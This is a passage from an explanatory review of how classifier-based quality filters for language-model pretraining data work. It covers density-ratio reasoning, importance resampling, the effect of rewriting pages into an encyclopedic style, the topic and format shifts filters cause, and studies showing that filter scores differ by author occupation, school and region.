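Real classifiers only approximate the ratio, and the approximation is likely to be worst for rare material. DCLM's classifier was trained on about 200,000 trusted documents, so a kind of page that makes up one in 100,000 of them would appear about twice. Two examples are far too few to estimate a ratio, so the score will depend on the words the page shares with more common kinds. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) also warns that ratios from classifiers can be severely biased when the two collections have little overlap. This may well be the case for machine-written instructions and ordinary web pages.

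### How the filter also filters the trusted set

The formula for the ratio lets us compare the filtered data with the trusted set directly. Suppose a filter keeps every page with a ratio above some cutoff, and these pages make up a fraction K of the pool. Each surviving kind then has a share of q(x)/K in the filtered data. Since q(x) equals p(x)/r(x), we can write that share as

`filtered(x) = p(x) / (K × r(x))`

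The filtered data lacks every kind of page in the trusted set that falls below the cutoff, and the remaining kinds appear in different proportions. Because of the division by r(x), pages that barely passed are the most over-represented. If the filter in the example keeps the top 41% of the pool, it keeps all exercises and explanations. Explanations then make up 98% of the filtered data, about twice their share of the trusted set, and exercises make up 2%, about half their share.

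Nait Saada and colleagues describe this as an implicit filtering of the trusted set. Training on the filtered web is like training on the trusted set with its low-scoring documents removed. To check this on real text, they ran the classifier on the trusted set, divided the documents into ten bands by score, and compared the filtered web pages with each band. As they tightened the filter, the selected pages came to resemble only the top-scoring bands.

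### Better answers, worse predictions

Most of the training experiments used 350-million-parameter language models trained on about 8 billion tokens. The pool was RedPajama-v2. The group tried several trusted sets, including OpenOrca, a collection of machine-written answers to instructions, and KnowledgePile, a collection of knowledge-rich web text. They then trained models on smaller and smaller fractions of the pool, always keeping the highest-scoring pages.

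Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, rose as the filter became stricter. Loss on the trusted set fell at first and then rose again, so the strictest filters produced models that answered more questions correctly but were worse at predicting the text the filter was meant to match. In the three-kind example, too, the light filter brings the data closer to the trusted set and the strict ones take it further away.

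In a more direct test, the group trained one model on a trusted set large enough to supply all the text it needed, and another on web pages that the filter had selected. The model trained on trusted text scored 50.1%, and the one trained on filtered pages scored 53.8%. This suggests that filtered pages are more than a substitute for scarce trusted text.

Nait Saada and colleagues explain the result by implicit filtering. They argue that the trusted documents least like the bulk of the web are the most likely to be good, and that the filter emphasises similar pages. This is plausible, but the filtered pages may also have covered more subjects or styles than the trusted set did. Comparing final scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

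### Matching the trusted set on purpose

Developers who want data with the trusted set's proportions can use importance resampling, which draws pages at random, with each page's chance proportional to its ratio. In the example, exercises are 1% of the pool and have a ratio of 5, so their weight is 5. Explanations get 40 × 1.25, or 50, and discussions get 59 × 0.76, or about 45. The draws therefore reproduce the trusted set's shares.

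*Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with coin flips. A pool of flips is 90% heads, and the target is a fair coin. Each tail has a higher ratio than each head, so picking the ten flips with the highest ratios gives ten tails. In the paper's simulation with a pool of 500 flips, resampling gave 50% heads on average.

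Xie and colleagues also tested the method on text, using Wikipedia and books as the target and the Pile as the pool. Small models trained on the resampled text averaged 82.3% on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Keeping the documents with the highest ratios gave 81.4%, and choosing at random gave 80.3%. A filter with GPT-3's random threshold gave 79.9%, which they suggest may be because such a filter had already been used in building the Pile.

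So matching the target can help, but whether it beats a strict filter seems to depend on the target. Nait Saada and colleagues compared their filter with CRISP, a form of importance sampling from *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered-Importance Sampling* (Grangier, Fan and colleagues, 2024). CRISP sorts the pool into thousands of clusters of similar text and counts how many trusted documents fall into each. During training, it picks a cluster according to those counts, then picks a random pool document from that cluster.

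When the trusted set consisted of ARC-Easy questions, CRISP gave lower loss on those questions and higher accuracy on the test than the filter did. Grangier and colleagues had similarly found that CRISP beat a classifier on all of the multiple-choice tests when they used questions from each test as the target. But when the trusted set was OpenOrca, CRISP gave lower loss on OpenOrca while the filter gave higher test accuracy.

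Selecting pages that resemble the trusted set evidently helps when the set consists of exam questions and success is measured by that exam. With a general collection such as OpenOrca, the filter's advantage must come from something other than resemblance, because the method that matched the collection more closely did worse.

An older study, *DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024), had already cast doubt on whether text that resembles a target task makes better training data. The researchers chose web text for four tasks and trained 125-million-parameter models on it. Neither a GPT-3-style classifier nor importance resampling consistently beat random selection, even though both picked text that looked more like the tasks. For a reading test built from Wikipedia passages, for example, the classifier picked encyclopedic prose. A method that estimated each document's effect on the trained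 model picked less similar text and got better results. Hand-written rules had already filtered the study's pool of text, which may have left less junk for a classifier to remove.

### A preference for short texts

A ratio also favors any feature that is more common in the trusted set than in the pool, whether or not it matters for quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than the average page in RedPajama-v2. Nait Saada and colleagues found that the classifier trained on OpenOrca treated short length as a sign of quality, while the one trained on KnowledgePile did not.

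Training on OpenOrca documents of different lengths did not remove the length preference. It disappeared only when the contrasting pool documents were chosen to match OpenOrca's shorter lengths, so that length no longer helped the classifier tell the two apart. Length is easy to measure, so a curator who suspects this problem can check for it. A preference for Wikipedia's style, which *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) examines, is harder to separate from content.

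The group also looked for less obvious shortcuts by training classifiers on benchmark questions and mapping the results by meaning. The highest-scoring web pages were often not the ones closest to the questions. This is weaker evidence than the length experiment, because other maps in the study show selected pages getting closer to the benchmarks as filtering becomes stricter, and all the maps reduce hundreds of dimensions to two.

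### Does cleaner data help with dirtier data?

If a score measured general quality, we might expect training on high-scoring pages to help a model with low-scoring pages too. A student who learns from well-written books can usually read badly written ones. Nait Saada and colleagues formalized this as a test they call data conditioning. Dataset A is better conditioned than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B at least as well as a model trained on B itself, given the same amount of training.

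With unlimited data and perfect training, a model trained on A could never do better on B than a model trained on B, which would already have the lowest possible loss there. But real training is limited, and a model can learn some patterns faster from clean examples than from dirty ones.

The group first controlled data quality by scrambling the order of the tokens in a chosen share of the documents. They trained models on mixtures with different amounts of scrambled text. Models trained on cleaner mixtures generally predicted dirtier mixtures better than models trained on the dirtier mixtures did. The exception was a model trained on no scrambled text. Curves fitted to models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters suggest that the effect persists at larger sizes, though it applies to a narrower range of mixtures as the amount of training text grows.

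They then repeated the test on real web pages, divided into bands by OpenOrca classifier score, and the neat order disappeared. Training on average-scoring pages gave better predictions of the bottom 30% than training on the bottom 30% did, which fits the usual idea of quality, but it also gave better predictions of the top 5% than training on the top 5% did. The group suggests that average pages may be more diverse.

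This is the study's most direct evidence that the score doesn't measure quality in general. It also weakens the case for strict filters, since a 10% cut discards the average-scoring pages that did so well in this test. A developer who cares only about benchmark scores could reasonably reply that the same strict cuts raised accuracy on ARC-Easy.

### Removing the bad or losing the good

The group itself favours filtering, which reliably improves benchmark results, and argues that it works by "removing the 'bad', not imitating the 'good'". On this view, it matters little that the filtered data doesn't match the trusted set, because the trusted set serves mainly to rank spam and garbled text lower. A somewhat odd collection of examples may do that well enough.

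However, when the group compared classifiers built from different trusted sets, the pages in the lowest-scoring tenth differed considerably from one classifier to another, while the average-scoring pages were similar. If every filter worked by finding the same junk, we would expect them to agree more about the worst pages. At least some of what each filter puts at the bottom probably reflects its trusted set.

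The mathematics behind the favourable conclusion also implies that the filter will reject some good pages. In the three-kind example, discussions made up 45% of the good text the curator chose, yet a 10% cut removed every discussion from the pool. Some web discussions are surely junk, but the ideal classifier in the example gives all discussions the same score, so the cut removes the useful ones too. Higher test accuracy can't rule out this loss, because it reflects only the average value of the pages that remain.

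How common such losses are in practice is still unknown, because Nait Saada and colleagues didn't sort the rejected pages into useful and useless ones. The low-scoring trusted documents could be mediocre, in which case losing similar web pages does little harm. They could also be good documents of a kind that is abundant on the web or that the curator under-sampled.

If the benefit comes mainly from removing bad text, a developer could remove less and still get much of it. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a pair of recent language models, describes a pipeline that works roughly this way. It removes clear noise aggressively but keeps documents with less certain scores, because the model may still learn about unusual material from them. The developers then rank the remaining documents and sample from several quality levels. A document kept in the first step may still never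 be used in training, so the ranking can cause some of the same losses more gradually.

### How far the results reach

A model with 350 million parameters is tiny by current standards, and 8 billion tokens is a small fraction of what developers now use, so the best keep fraction may well change with scale. Nait Saada and colleagues tested several model sizes and training lengths and found no clear trend once they allowed for noise in the scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), which ranks pages by their closeness to benchmark questions, reported that larger models do better with looser filtering. Nait Saada's group attributes the disagreement to that paper's reliance on extrapolation.

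Newer evidence favours looser filtering at larger scales. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's engineers got the best results by keeping the top three quality tiers at the smallest scale they tested and the top six at the largest. A strict cut that looks best on a small model could remove text that would help a larger one. These small experiments also can't show whether a large model needs a filter at all.

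The choice of tests matters as much as model size. The study mainly used ARC, MMLU (which covers many school and university subjects) and a test of reasoning about mathematics and code. No trusted set was best on all three. The mixture behind DCLM's classifier did well across the tests, while KnowledgePile helped more on factual ones such as ARC.

Grangier and colleagues found that selecting training text to match one test can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on another. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model, trained on unselected web text, scored 62.2% on the reasoning test and 58.4% on ARC-Easy. When they selected text to match the reasoning test, the score on that test rose to 70.1%, but accuracy on ARC-Easy fell 16 points to 42.4%, a loss that running only the reasoning test would have missed.

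## Do filters judge content, or style and subject?

Testing whether a filter rewards an encyclopedic style requires changing a page's style while keeping its information the same. Mateusz Klimaszewski and Piotr Andruszkiewicz tried this in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, which they presented at ACL 2026, a conference on language processing.

### The same facts in an encyclopedia's style

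They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a large language model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. They told the model to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia, which imitate ratings by the language models Mixtral and Nemotron.

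| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that rose from 2 or below to 3 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia (Mixtral) | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nvidia (Nemotron) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

Pages are usually kept if they score at least 3, so the last column shows how many rejected pages would have passed in the new style. Six per cent is a lot for FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. At a stricter threshold of 4, its classifier still let through about 1% of pages because of the rewriting, and did worse than the other two. The agreement between the three classifiers is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them are built on the same embedding model, which processes at most 512 tokens at a time.

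One of the pages was a chatty review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. The reviewer calls it one of the most perfect cups they have had. The rewritten version has a heading and reports that "a user recently prepared a cup of tea". Rewriting raised the page's score from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, so FineWeb-Edu would now keep it. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee what a page contains. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text planted by an attacker often survives quality filters.

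Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sorted FineWeb pages into 26 subject areas and scored 20,000 from each with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Rewriting the pages raised the average score in every area. In books and literature, nearly three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median original page. Scores differed a good deal between areas even before rewriting, with science among the highest.

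### What this means for rejected pages

The experiment was about pages that pass the filter, but it also has an implication for pages that fail. If a page passes once a model has rewritten it, the filter had been rejecting the same information in its original form. For example, a rambling forum post on how to repair an old loom may fail where an encyclopedia article with the same instructions would pass, and the instructions may not be available anywhere else.

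Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz show that style can decide whether a page passes the filter, but not how often filters reject useful pages because of it. They didn't check how many of the newly accepted pages were useful, and losing the tea review would matter little.

Rewriting may also improve a page by making a disorganised explanation easier to follow, and a model might learn more from the result. The prompt behind FineWeb-Edu lists coherence and a "clear and consistent writing style" among its criteria, so a classifier that scores tidier text higher is partly doing what its developers asked. There is some evidence that tidying helps. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) reports that rewriting computer code for clarity and correctness raised scores on two programming tests much more than selecting code by a language model's ratings did. But that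 rewriting could also fix mistakes, whereas the Wikipedia-style rewriting was supposed to leave the content alone.

It didn't always succeed. In one published example, Qwen ended a page about a classroom worksheet with a new sentence recommending it to teachers. The paper acknowledges that small additions like this make the percentages approximate, but they seem unlikely to explain a rise in all 26 subject areas.

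### Which subjects and formats survive

Rewriting a page changes its style but not its subject. To see how filters change the mix of subjects, Wettig, Lo and colleagues built WebOrganizer, which they describe in *Organize the Web* (2025). One classifier assigns each page to one of 24 topics, such as health or games, and another assigns it to one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or user review. The researchers trained both classifiers on labels from a much larger language model.

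The team started with 200 billion tokens of web text, already filtered with hand-written rules and deduplicated. They kept the 30 billion tokens that scored highest on FineWeb-Edu's classifier and, separately, the 30 billion that scored highest on DCLM's. The table shows some of the larger changes.

| Kind of page | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Topics* | | | |
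| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| History | 2.3% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Games | 3.0% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Fashion and beauty | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| *Formats* | | | |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

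FineWeb-Edu's filter kept around 63% of the text in knowledge articles, which are neutral reference pages like Wikipedia's, about 2% of the text in user reviews, and about 3% for games. We calculated these shares from each category's size before and after filtering. Knowledge articles made up 3.6% of the original 200 billion tokens, or 7.2 billion. Each filter kept 15% of the tokens, and knowledge articles made up 15.2% of the 30 billion that FineWeb-Edu's kept, or about 4.6 billion.

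DCLM's filter kept about 23% of the text on games and 43% of the creative writing, while FineWeb-Edu's kept 10% of the creative writing. A novelist's website would be much more likely to pass DCLM's filter than FineWeb-Edu's, although developers use both to select "high-quality" text. News articles fared worse under DCLM's filter.

These shifts could be harmless if the favoured categories contain more useful pages. Wettig and colleagues tested how much the shifts matter by copying each filter's mix of topics and formats but choosing pages at random within each category. They trained models with about 1.4 billion parameters on the resulting datasets, then measured the models' average accuracy on nine tests and their perplexity on unfiltered web text they had not seen.

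| Training data | Average accuracy | Perplexity on unfiltered text |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 51.6% | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu's mix, random pages within it | 53.8% | 12.9 |
| Pages chosen by FineWeb-Edu's classifier | 54.2% | 14.7 |
| DCLM's mix, random pages within it | 52.8% | 12.5 |
| Pages chosen by DCLM's classifier | 55.1% | 14.0 |

For FineWeb-Edu, the mix of subjects and formats alone produced 2.2 of the 2.6 points of improvement, or 84%. Much of the classifier's benefit, at least on these tests, comes from favoring certain subjects and formats. Its choice of particular pages within them added only 0.4 points, which could easily be noise.

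Choosing the individual pages added little accuracy, but it caused most of the loss in predicting ordinary web text. Copying the mix raised perplexity by 0.8, and choosing the pages raised it by another 1.8. A model doesn't need to predict the junk in ordinary web text well, but presumably some of the text it got worse at predicting is not junk.

For DCLM, by contrast, the mix of categories accounted for only about a third of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from choosing between pages in the same category. This gives more support to the idea that filters assess content, but doesn't prove it. Within a category, the classifier might be selecting accurate and informative pages, or pages that sound like the chatbot answers in its trusted set. The categories are also so broad that a preference for one subject over another can count as a choice within a category. Mathematics, for example,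 is grouped with the other sciences under science and technology.

A further experiment suggests that the filters' subject preferences reduce model accuracy. Wettig and colleagues tuned the mix of categories to do well on two tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, the second of which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. They then used each classifier only to pick the best pages within each category. Average accuracy rose to 56.2% with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 56.1% with DCLM's. On HellaSwag, accuracy was 57.5% with random pages, 56.0% with FineWeb-Edu's original selection, and 62.5% when its classifier was used with the new mix. The mix was tuned partly for HellaSwag, so a large gain there is expected, but the average also covers seven other tests.

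### How a large model's preferences reach a small one

FineWeb-Edu's classifier learned from Llama's ratings, so a preference for some style or subject could have started with Llama. The classifier uses a linear regression, which predicts roughly the average rating of pages with similar features. Random errors in Llama's ratings therefore mostly cancel out, but if Llama consistently overrates one kind of page, the classifier will tend to overrate it too.

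Suppose Llama adds half a point to every page in an encyclopedic style, and also makes random errors of about one point. Over 100 similar pages, the random errors average out to about a tenth of a point, but the extra half point remains no matter how many pages Llama rates. An encyclopedic page that deserves 2.1 then gets about 2.6, which rounds to 3, so the filter keeps it. A forum post that deserves 2.4 gets about 2.4, which rounds to 2, so the filter removes it.

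The small model can also introduce its own biases. If most encyclopedic pages in its training data are educational, it may learn to give high scores to encyclopedic wording, even on pages that Llama would score lower for thin content.

To test whether the large model's ratings were at fault, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to rate 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's criteria, with three students per page. The students' ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a later version of the original rater. The researchers conclude that a significant part of the problem comes from the large model's ratings.

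This is suggestive, but the sample was unusual. It was drawn from the pages whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, then balanced so that each of Llama's ratings was equally common. Most web pages get low ratings, so the sample contained far more highly rated pages than normal, and a fallible rater's high ratings are the most likely to be too high. An average gap also can't show a bias towards any particular style. If Llama rated every page 0.77 points too high, the ranking would be the same, and a curator could correct for it by raising the threshold.

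Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, examined the preferences of a different pair of models in more detail. They showed GPT-3.5 two texts at a time and asked which had the better writing style, contained more facts and trivia, had more educational value, or required more expertise. They collected judgments on about 250,000 pairs for each question, then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to give each text a score s. Its scores had to fit this formula, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

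`P(B preferred to A) = σ(s_B − s_A)`

If B scores 1 point higher, GPT-3.5 would prefer it about 73% of the time, and if B scores 2 points higher, about 88%. The small model agreed with more than 93% of GPT-3.5's confident judgments on pairs it hadn't seen.

The prompt told GPT-3.5 to ignore the texts' language, length and order. It still tended to favour a text because of its position, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They made no similar correction for language, and the small model's ratings of Wikipedia articles were biased towards English. This bias may not have come entirely from GPT-3.5, because the Wikipedia articles it judged were all in English. The small model could have developed it by scoring languages it had seen little of in training.

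Wettig and colleagues also noticed that some texts with high ratings for educational value were about schools or universities but didn't teach anything. FineWeb-Edu's classifier seems to rate such texts highly too. The page about the classroom worksheet on binary code in the rewriting study scored 4.17 out of 5 even before Qwen rewrote it. That page describes the worksheet's contents for teachers but doesn't explain binary code.

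The QuRating team then applied their ratings to web pages from the *AboutMe* dataset, where people and businesses describe themselves. They kept the top 10% of pages on each criterion. Selecting for required expertise kept 66% of postdoctoral fellows' pages, about 1% of florists' pages, and almost none of wedding planners' pages. Selecting for educational value kept 45% of classroom teachers' pages and 1% of the pages by bands and manicurists.

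Some of this is expected given the questions. A researcher's page probably takes more expertise to understand than a florist's, and a band's page may have no educational value. But a developer who uses such a score to measure general quality is also choosing whose pages the model is trained on.

The strength of these preferences depends on how developers use the scores. As an alternative to a cut-off, the team rescaled the scores to have a standard deviation of 1, then drew pages at random with probability proportional to exp(s/2), where s is a page's rescaled score. A page two standard deviations above the average is about seven times as likely to be drawn as one two standard deviations below, but every page has some chance. Under this scheme, selecting for expertise kept 22% of the postdoctoral fellows' pages and 7% of the florists'.

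The strict cut-off's stronger preference for certain subjects brought no extra benefit on average in models with 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained these models on text selected for educational value, and both the cut-off and the random draw gave an average of 46.7% on ten tests, compared with 44.9% for unselected text. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 8.96 to 10.59 with the cut-off and fell slightly to 8.91 with the random draw.

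Writing style was a poor basis for selection. Models trained on the texts with the highest style ratings averaged 43.4%, worse than models trained on randomly selected texts. GPT-3.5 judged style by how "polished and beautiful" the writing was, which isn't quite the same as how encyclopedic it was, but the result still weakens the case for removing informative pages because they are badly written.

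### Do scorers favour machine-written text?

There are good reasons to suspect that filters judge style. DCLM's classifier learned from a trusted set full of machine-written answers, so it probably favours similar phrasing. Earlier studies cited in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) found that language models used as judges tend to favour their own output and longer answers. If Llama has the same biases when it rates web pages, a classifier trained on its ratings will probably learn them.

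In the same paper, four language-model judges and six human experts ranked four versions of a text collection in the same order of quality. But the gain in rated quality did not make the collection more useful to a system that looked up answers in it. People can evidently be impressed by the same qualities as the models, even when those qualities don't make the text more useful for that task.

Direct evidence on the scorers is limited. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, a machine-written corpus based mainly on Wikipedia articles. Propella-1, an automatic quality scorer, rated SYNTH well above several web corpora for educational value. But SYNTH was designed to teach and covers subjects that Wikipedia's editors consider important, so it might have scored well even if people had written it. The high rating may also be deserved, since a model with about 600 million parameters did better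 on tests after training on SYNTH than otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDFs.

In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared machine-written YouTube comments with more than 2 million human ones written before chatbots were common. They report that the machine-written comments survived the kind of filtering developers use for training data, despite being less diverse than the human comments. This suggests that filters won't reliably keep such text out, but it doesn't show that they favour it.

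The rewriting study comes closest to a direct test, since it compares human and machine versions of the same page. However, Qwen wrote all the Wikipedia-style versions, so their higher scores could reflect Wikipedia's style, Qwen's own, or both. Asking Qwen to rewrite the same pages as casual blog posts would help separate the two. If those versions also scored higher than the originals, the classifiers would be responding to something about machine-written text besides its resemblance to an encyclopedia.

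## Whose writing scores low?

People differ in what they write about and how they write, so a filter that gives high scores to encyclopedic pages about science may give low scores to writing by some groups of people, even if it has no information about authors. To check this, researchers need text whose authors they know something about, and web crawls rarely include such details. One team used school newspapers, and another used the "about me" pages on websites.

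### High-school newspapers

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues (2022) collected 910,000 articles that students at 1,410 American high schools published between 2010 and 2019. They matched each school's newspaper to census figures for the area. They then scored the articles with their replica of GPT-3's filter, whose trusted set combines Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit.

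Student articles generally scored lower than professional journalism, as expected, since the trusted set contains a lot of news. Scores also varied widely among the student articles. A report on an advertising campaign with the American football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99, while a profile of a graduating student who advised younger pupils to stay awake with "lots of coffee" scored 0.001.

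The team ran a regression on 10,000 opinion pieces to estimate how each feature of a piece affects its score when the others are held fixed. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 0.35 higher than pieces about food on the filter's scale from 0 to 1. Pieces containing words like "I" or "you" scored 0.05 lower, and doubling a piece's length added 0.09.

The main analysis compared schools. The team averaged the scores of each newspaper's articles and ran a second regression on the 968 schools with enough data.

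| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 points |
| 10 percentage points more adults with a degree | +0.6 points |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 point |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 points |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 points |

Each of these effects is modest, and the whole regression explains only about 14% of the variation between schools. Wealth alone also doesn't explain why public schools score higher.

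Still, the effects add up. For the newspaper of a public school with 2,000 students in an entirely urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, the regression predicts an average score of about 0.36. For the newspaper of a public school with 250 students in an entirely rural county, where 20% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000, it predicts about 0.22. Under GPT-3's random draw, an article with a score of 0.36 has a 1.2% chance of being kept, and one with a score of 0.22 has a 0.6% chance. The first is twice as likely to survive, although the filter would almost certainly discard either one. Most surviving articles will have scores near 1, and the averages are a poor guide to how many of those each school has.

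It is hard to tell which of these factors matters most, because they tend to occur together. When Gururangan and colleagues added the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote to the regression, education and school size still had statistically significant effects, but home values and rural location no longer did. The team kept the original version because they thought wealth and geography were more likely than parents' politics to explain how students write. That seems reasonable, but these data can't show whether it is right. In another version that included each school's racial make-up, the shares of Black and Hispanic students had no significant effect, and home values again lost significance.

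The school regression also doesn't control for article topic or length. The score gap between rural and urban schools is smaller than the effect of doubling the length of an opinion piece. Rural newspapers might score lower simply because they print shorter articles or more announcements. The corpus would lose rural writing either way, but a curator would correct a bias toward long articles differently from a bias toward urban prose.

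The schools aren't a representative sample, because they all used the same website template and kept their archives online. The poorest schools may have no online newspaper.

### Comparison with other standards of quality

The same study tested whether the filter's scores agree with three human standards of quality. For the first, the team scored about 17,600 articles from news outlets that a fact-checking site had rated reliable or unreliable. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly. An article claiming that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death scored 0.93.

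The second test used 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for people whose first language is not English. The correlation between the examiners' grades and the filter's scores was only 0.12, so the grades account for 1% to 2% of the variation in scores. The essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether it is best to travel in a guided group averaged 0.05. The travel essays tended to include personal experiences.

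For the third test, the team scored books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Non-fiction and novels scored well, but poetry and plays scored lower than even fan fiction. Some of the prize-winning books came from the same collection as the books in the trusted set, which should have raised their scores.

Brown and colleagues didn't design GPT-3's filter to check facts or judge poetry, and a false news story is still written like news, so these results don't show that the filter didn't work as intended. The exam result is harder to justify, because a curator who wanted competent writing would have lost nearly all the essays on one question and kept many on another from the same exam.

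### Ten million websites

In *AboutMe* (2024), Li Lucy and colleagues went beyond school newspapers and GPT-3's filter, testing several filters on much more of the web. They searched Common Crawl for websites with a page whose address contained a phrase such as "about-me", "about-us" or "bio", and found 10.3 million such sites. They took information about the author from that page, but ran the filters on another page picked at random from the same site, to score the author's ordinary writing instead of the self-description.

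One program grouped the sites into 50 topics by their vocabulary, and another separated sites belonging to individuals (2.6 million) from those belonging to organisations (7.7 million). A language model looked for phrases in which people stated their own role, such as "I am a designer". A fourth program used place names to assign 6.5 million sites to a country, and the country was correct for 91% of the 200 pages checked.

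The team tested ten filters. Five were learned quality filters, one was the MassiveText set of hand-written rules, and four were language detectors, which estimate whether a page is in English. Four of the learned filters had the same design as the GPT-3 replica and the same contrasting examples, so they differed only in their trusted sets. The fifth was CCNet's perplexity model.

For most filters, the team looked at which pages scored in the top 10% and which in the bottom 10%. If a filter scored an occupation's pages like any others, about 10% of them would be in each group. The table shows some of the occupations furthest from 10% for the four classifiers.

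| Trusted set | Share of pages in the top 10% | Share of pages in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit (as in GPT-3) | news correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | home inspectors 33%, estate agents 23% |
| Pages linked from Reddit (as in the Pile) | game developers 43%, software engineers 34% | home inspectors 31%, quilters 21% |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia (as in Meta's first LLaMA) | news correspondents 32%, historians 30% | quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |
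| Wikipedia alone | sopranos 33%, composers 31% | wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |

Writers score higher when their subjects are common in the trusted set. Reddit users share many links about software, and Wikipedia has long articles about music. The ratio p(x)/q(x) predicts this pattern. Pages about home inspection, for example, should score low because the subject is much more common on business websites than in an encyclopedia.

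Changing the method also changes whose writing scores well. The classifier with only Wikipedia in its trusted set and CCNet's perplexity model both learned from Wikipedia, but they ranked the 50 topics quite differently, with a correlation of 0.38. CCNet's model gave its best scores to pages about law and its worst to pages about women's fashion and online shops.

Specialist vocabulary seems to increase these differences. Lucy and colleagues identified words typical of each role, then looked at pages that used more of them than average. These pages tended to score even higher in roles that already scored well, but in the lowest-scoring roles they scored no better than other pages, or worse. A quilter's page may therefore not score any higher for using more quilting terms.

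### Prestige, organisations and countries

More prestigious occupations tended to score higher on all five learned quality filters. The correlations between an occupation's average score and its prestige rating in an American survey ranged from 0.17 to 0.23. These are statistically significant but small, with prestige accounting for only 3% to 5% of the variation in scores between occupations. Salary correlated significantly with scores from only one filter, the perplexity model. The filters may well be responding to subjects that people in prestigious occupations write about, such as science, rather than to status itself.

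Individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' pages, although the researchers had expected the reverse because organisations can pay for editing. The GPT-3-style classifier put 15% of individuals' pages in its top tenth, compared with 8% of organisations' pages. This is partly because organisations run most of the online shops and product sites, which score badly. But individuals also scored significantly higher within 46 of the 50 topics. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The one exception among the filters was the classifier that used pages cited by Wikipedia as its trusted set. It gave individuals significantly higher scores in only 16 topics.

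An individual's long, chatty blog may score higher than a company's polished catalogue, so having more resources doesn't guarantee a higher score.

Geographic differences depend on the type of filter. The largest came from CLD2, a language detector used in building the Pile, which removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. At the cut-off used, however, it removed only about 5% of all pages, so most pages from Eastern Asia still passed.

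Some of this gap reflects subject matter, because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites were in a single low-scoring topic about equipment and manufacturing. But Asian sites still had the lowest scores of any region on all four language detectors after the team adjusted for topic, page length and other features. The team found two causes in the passages that the detectors had classed as not English. Some passages were in English but contained unfamiliar names of people, places or products. Others were in another language, because the site offered a translation or its author switched between languages. A detector that gives one score to a whole page can therefore remove the English text on a mixed-language page along with the rest.

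The quality classifiers showed much less regional bias. With the other features held fixed, the GPT-3-style classifier's scores for news sites and for cleaning and repair firms differed by almost one standard deviation. The differences between continents were less than a tenth of that. Sites in the United States, Britain and other core English-speaking countries even scored slightly lower than similar sites elsewhere. Topic, region, length and the other features explained only about 12% of the variation in this classifier's scores.

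Countries' total gross domestic product (GDP) had no significant relation to scores either, once the team left out China, which has a very large economy and low scores. But total GDP doesn't measure how rich a country's people are. India's economy is far larger than New Zealand's, although the average New Zealander is much richer. Because the team didn't use income per person, the result doesn't show whether filters favour people in rich countries.

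### Which results still apply?

The three classifiers modelled on GPT-3, the Pile and LLaMA are now dated. Newer models more often rely on scorers like those behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a small language model, found that a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM worked well for English web text. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model whose training data also includes FineWeb-Edu.

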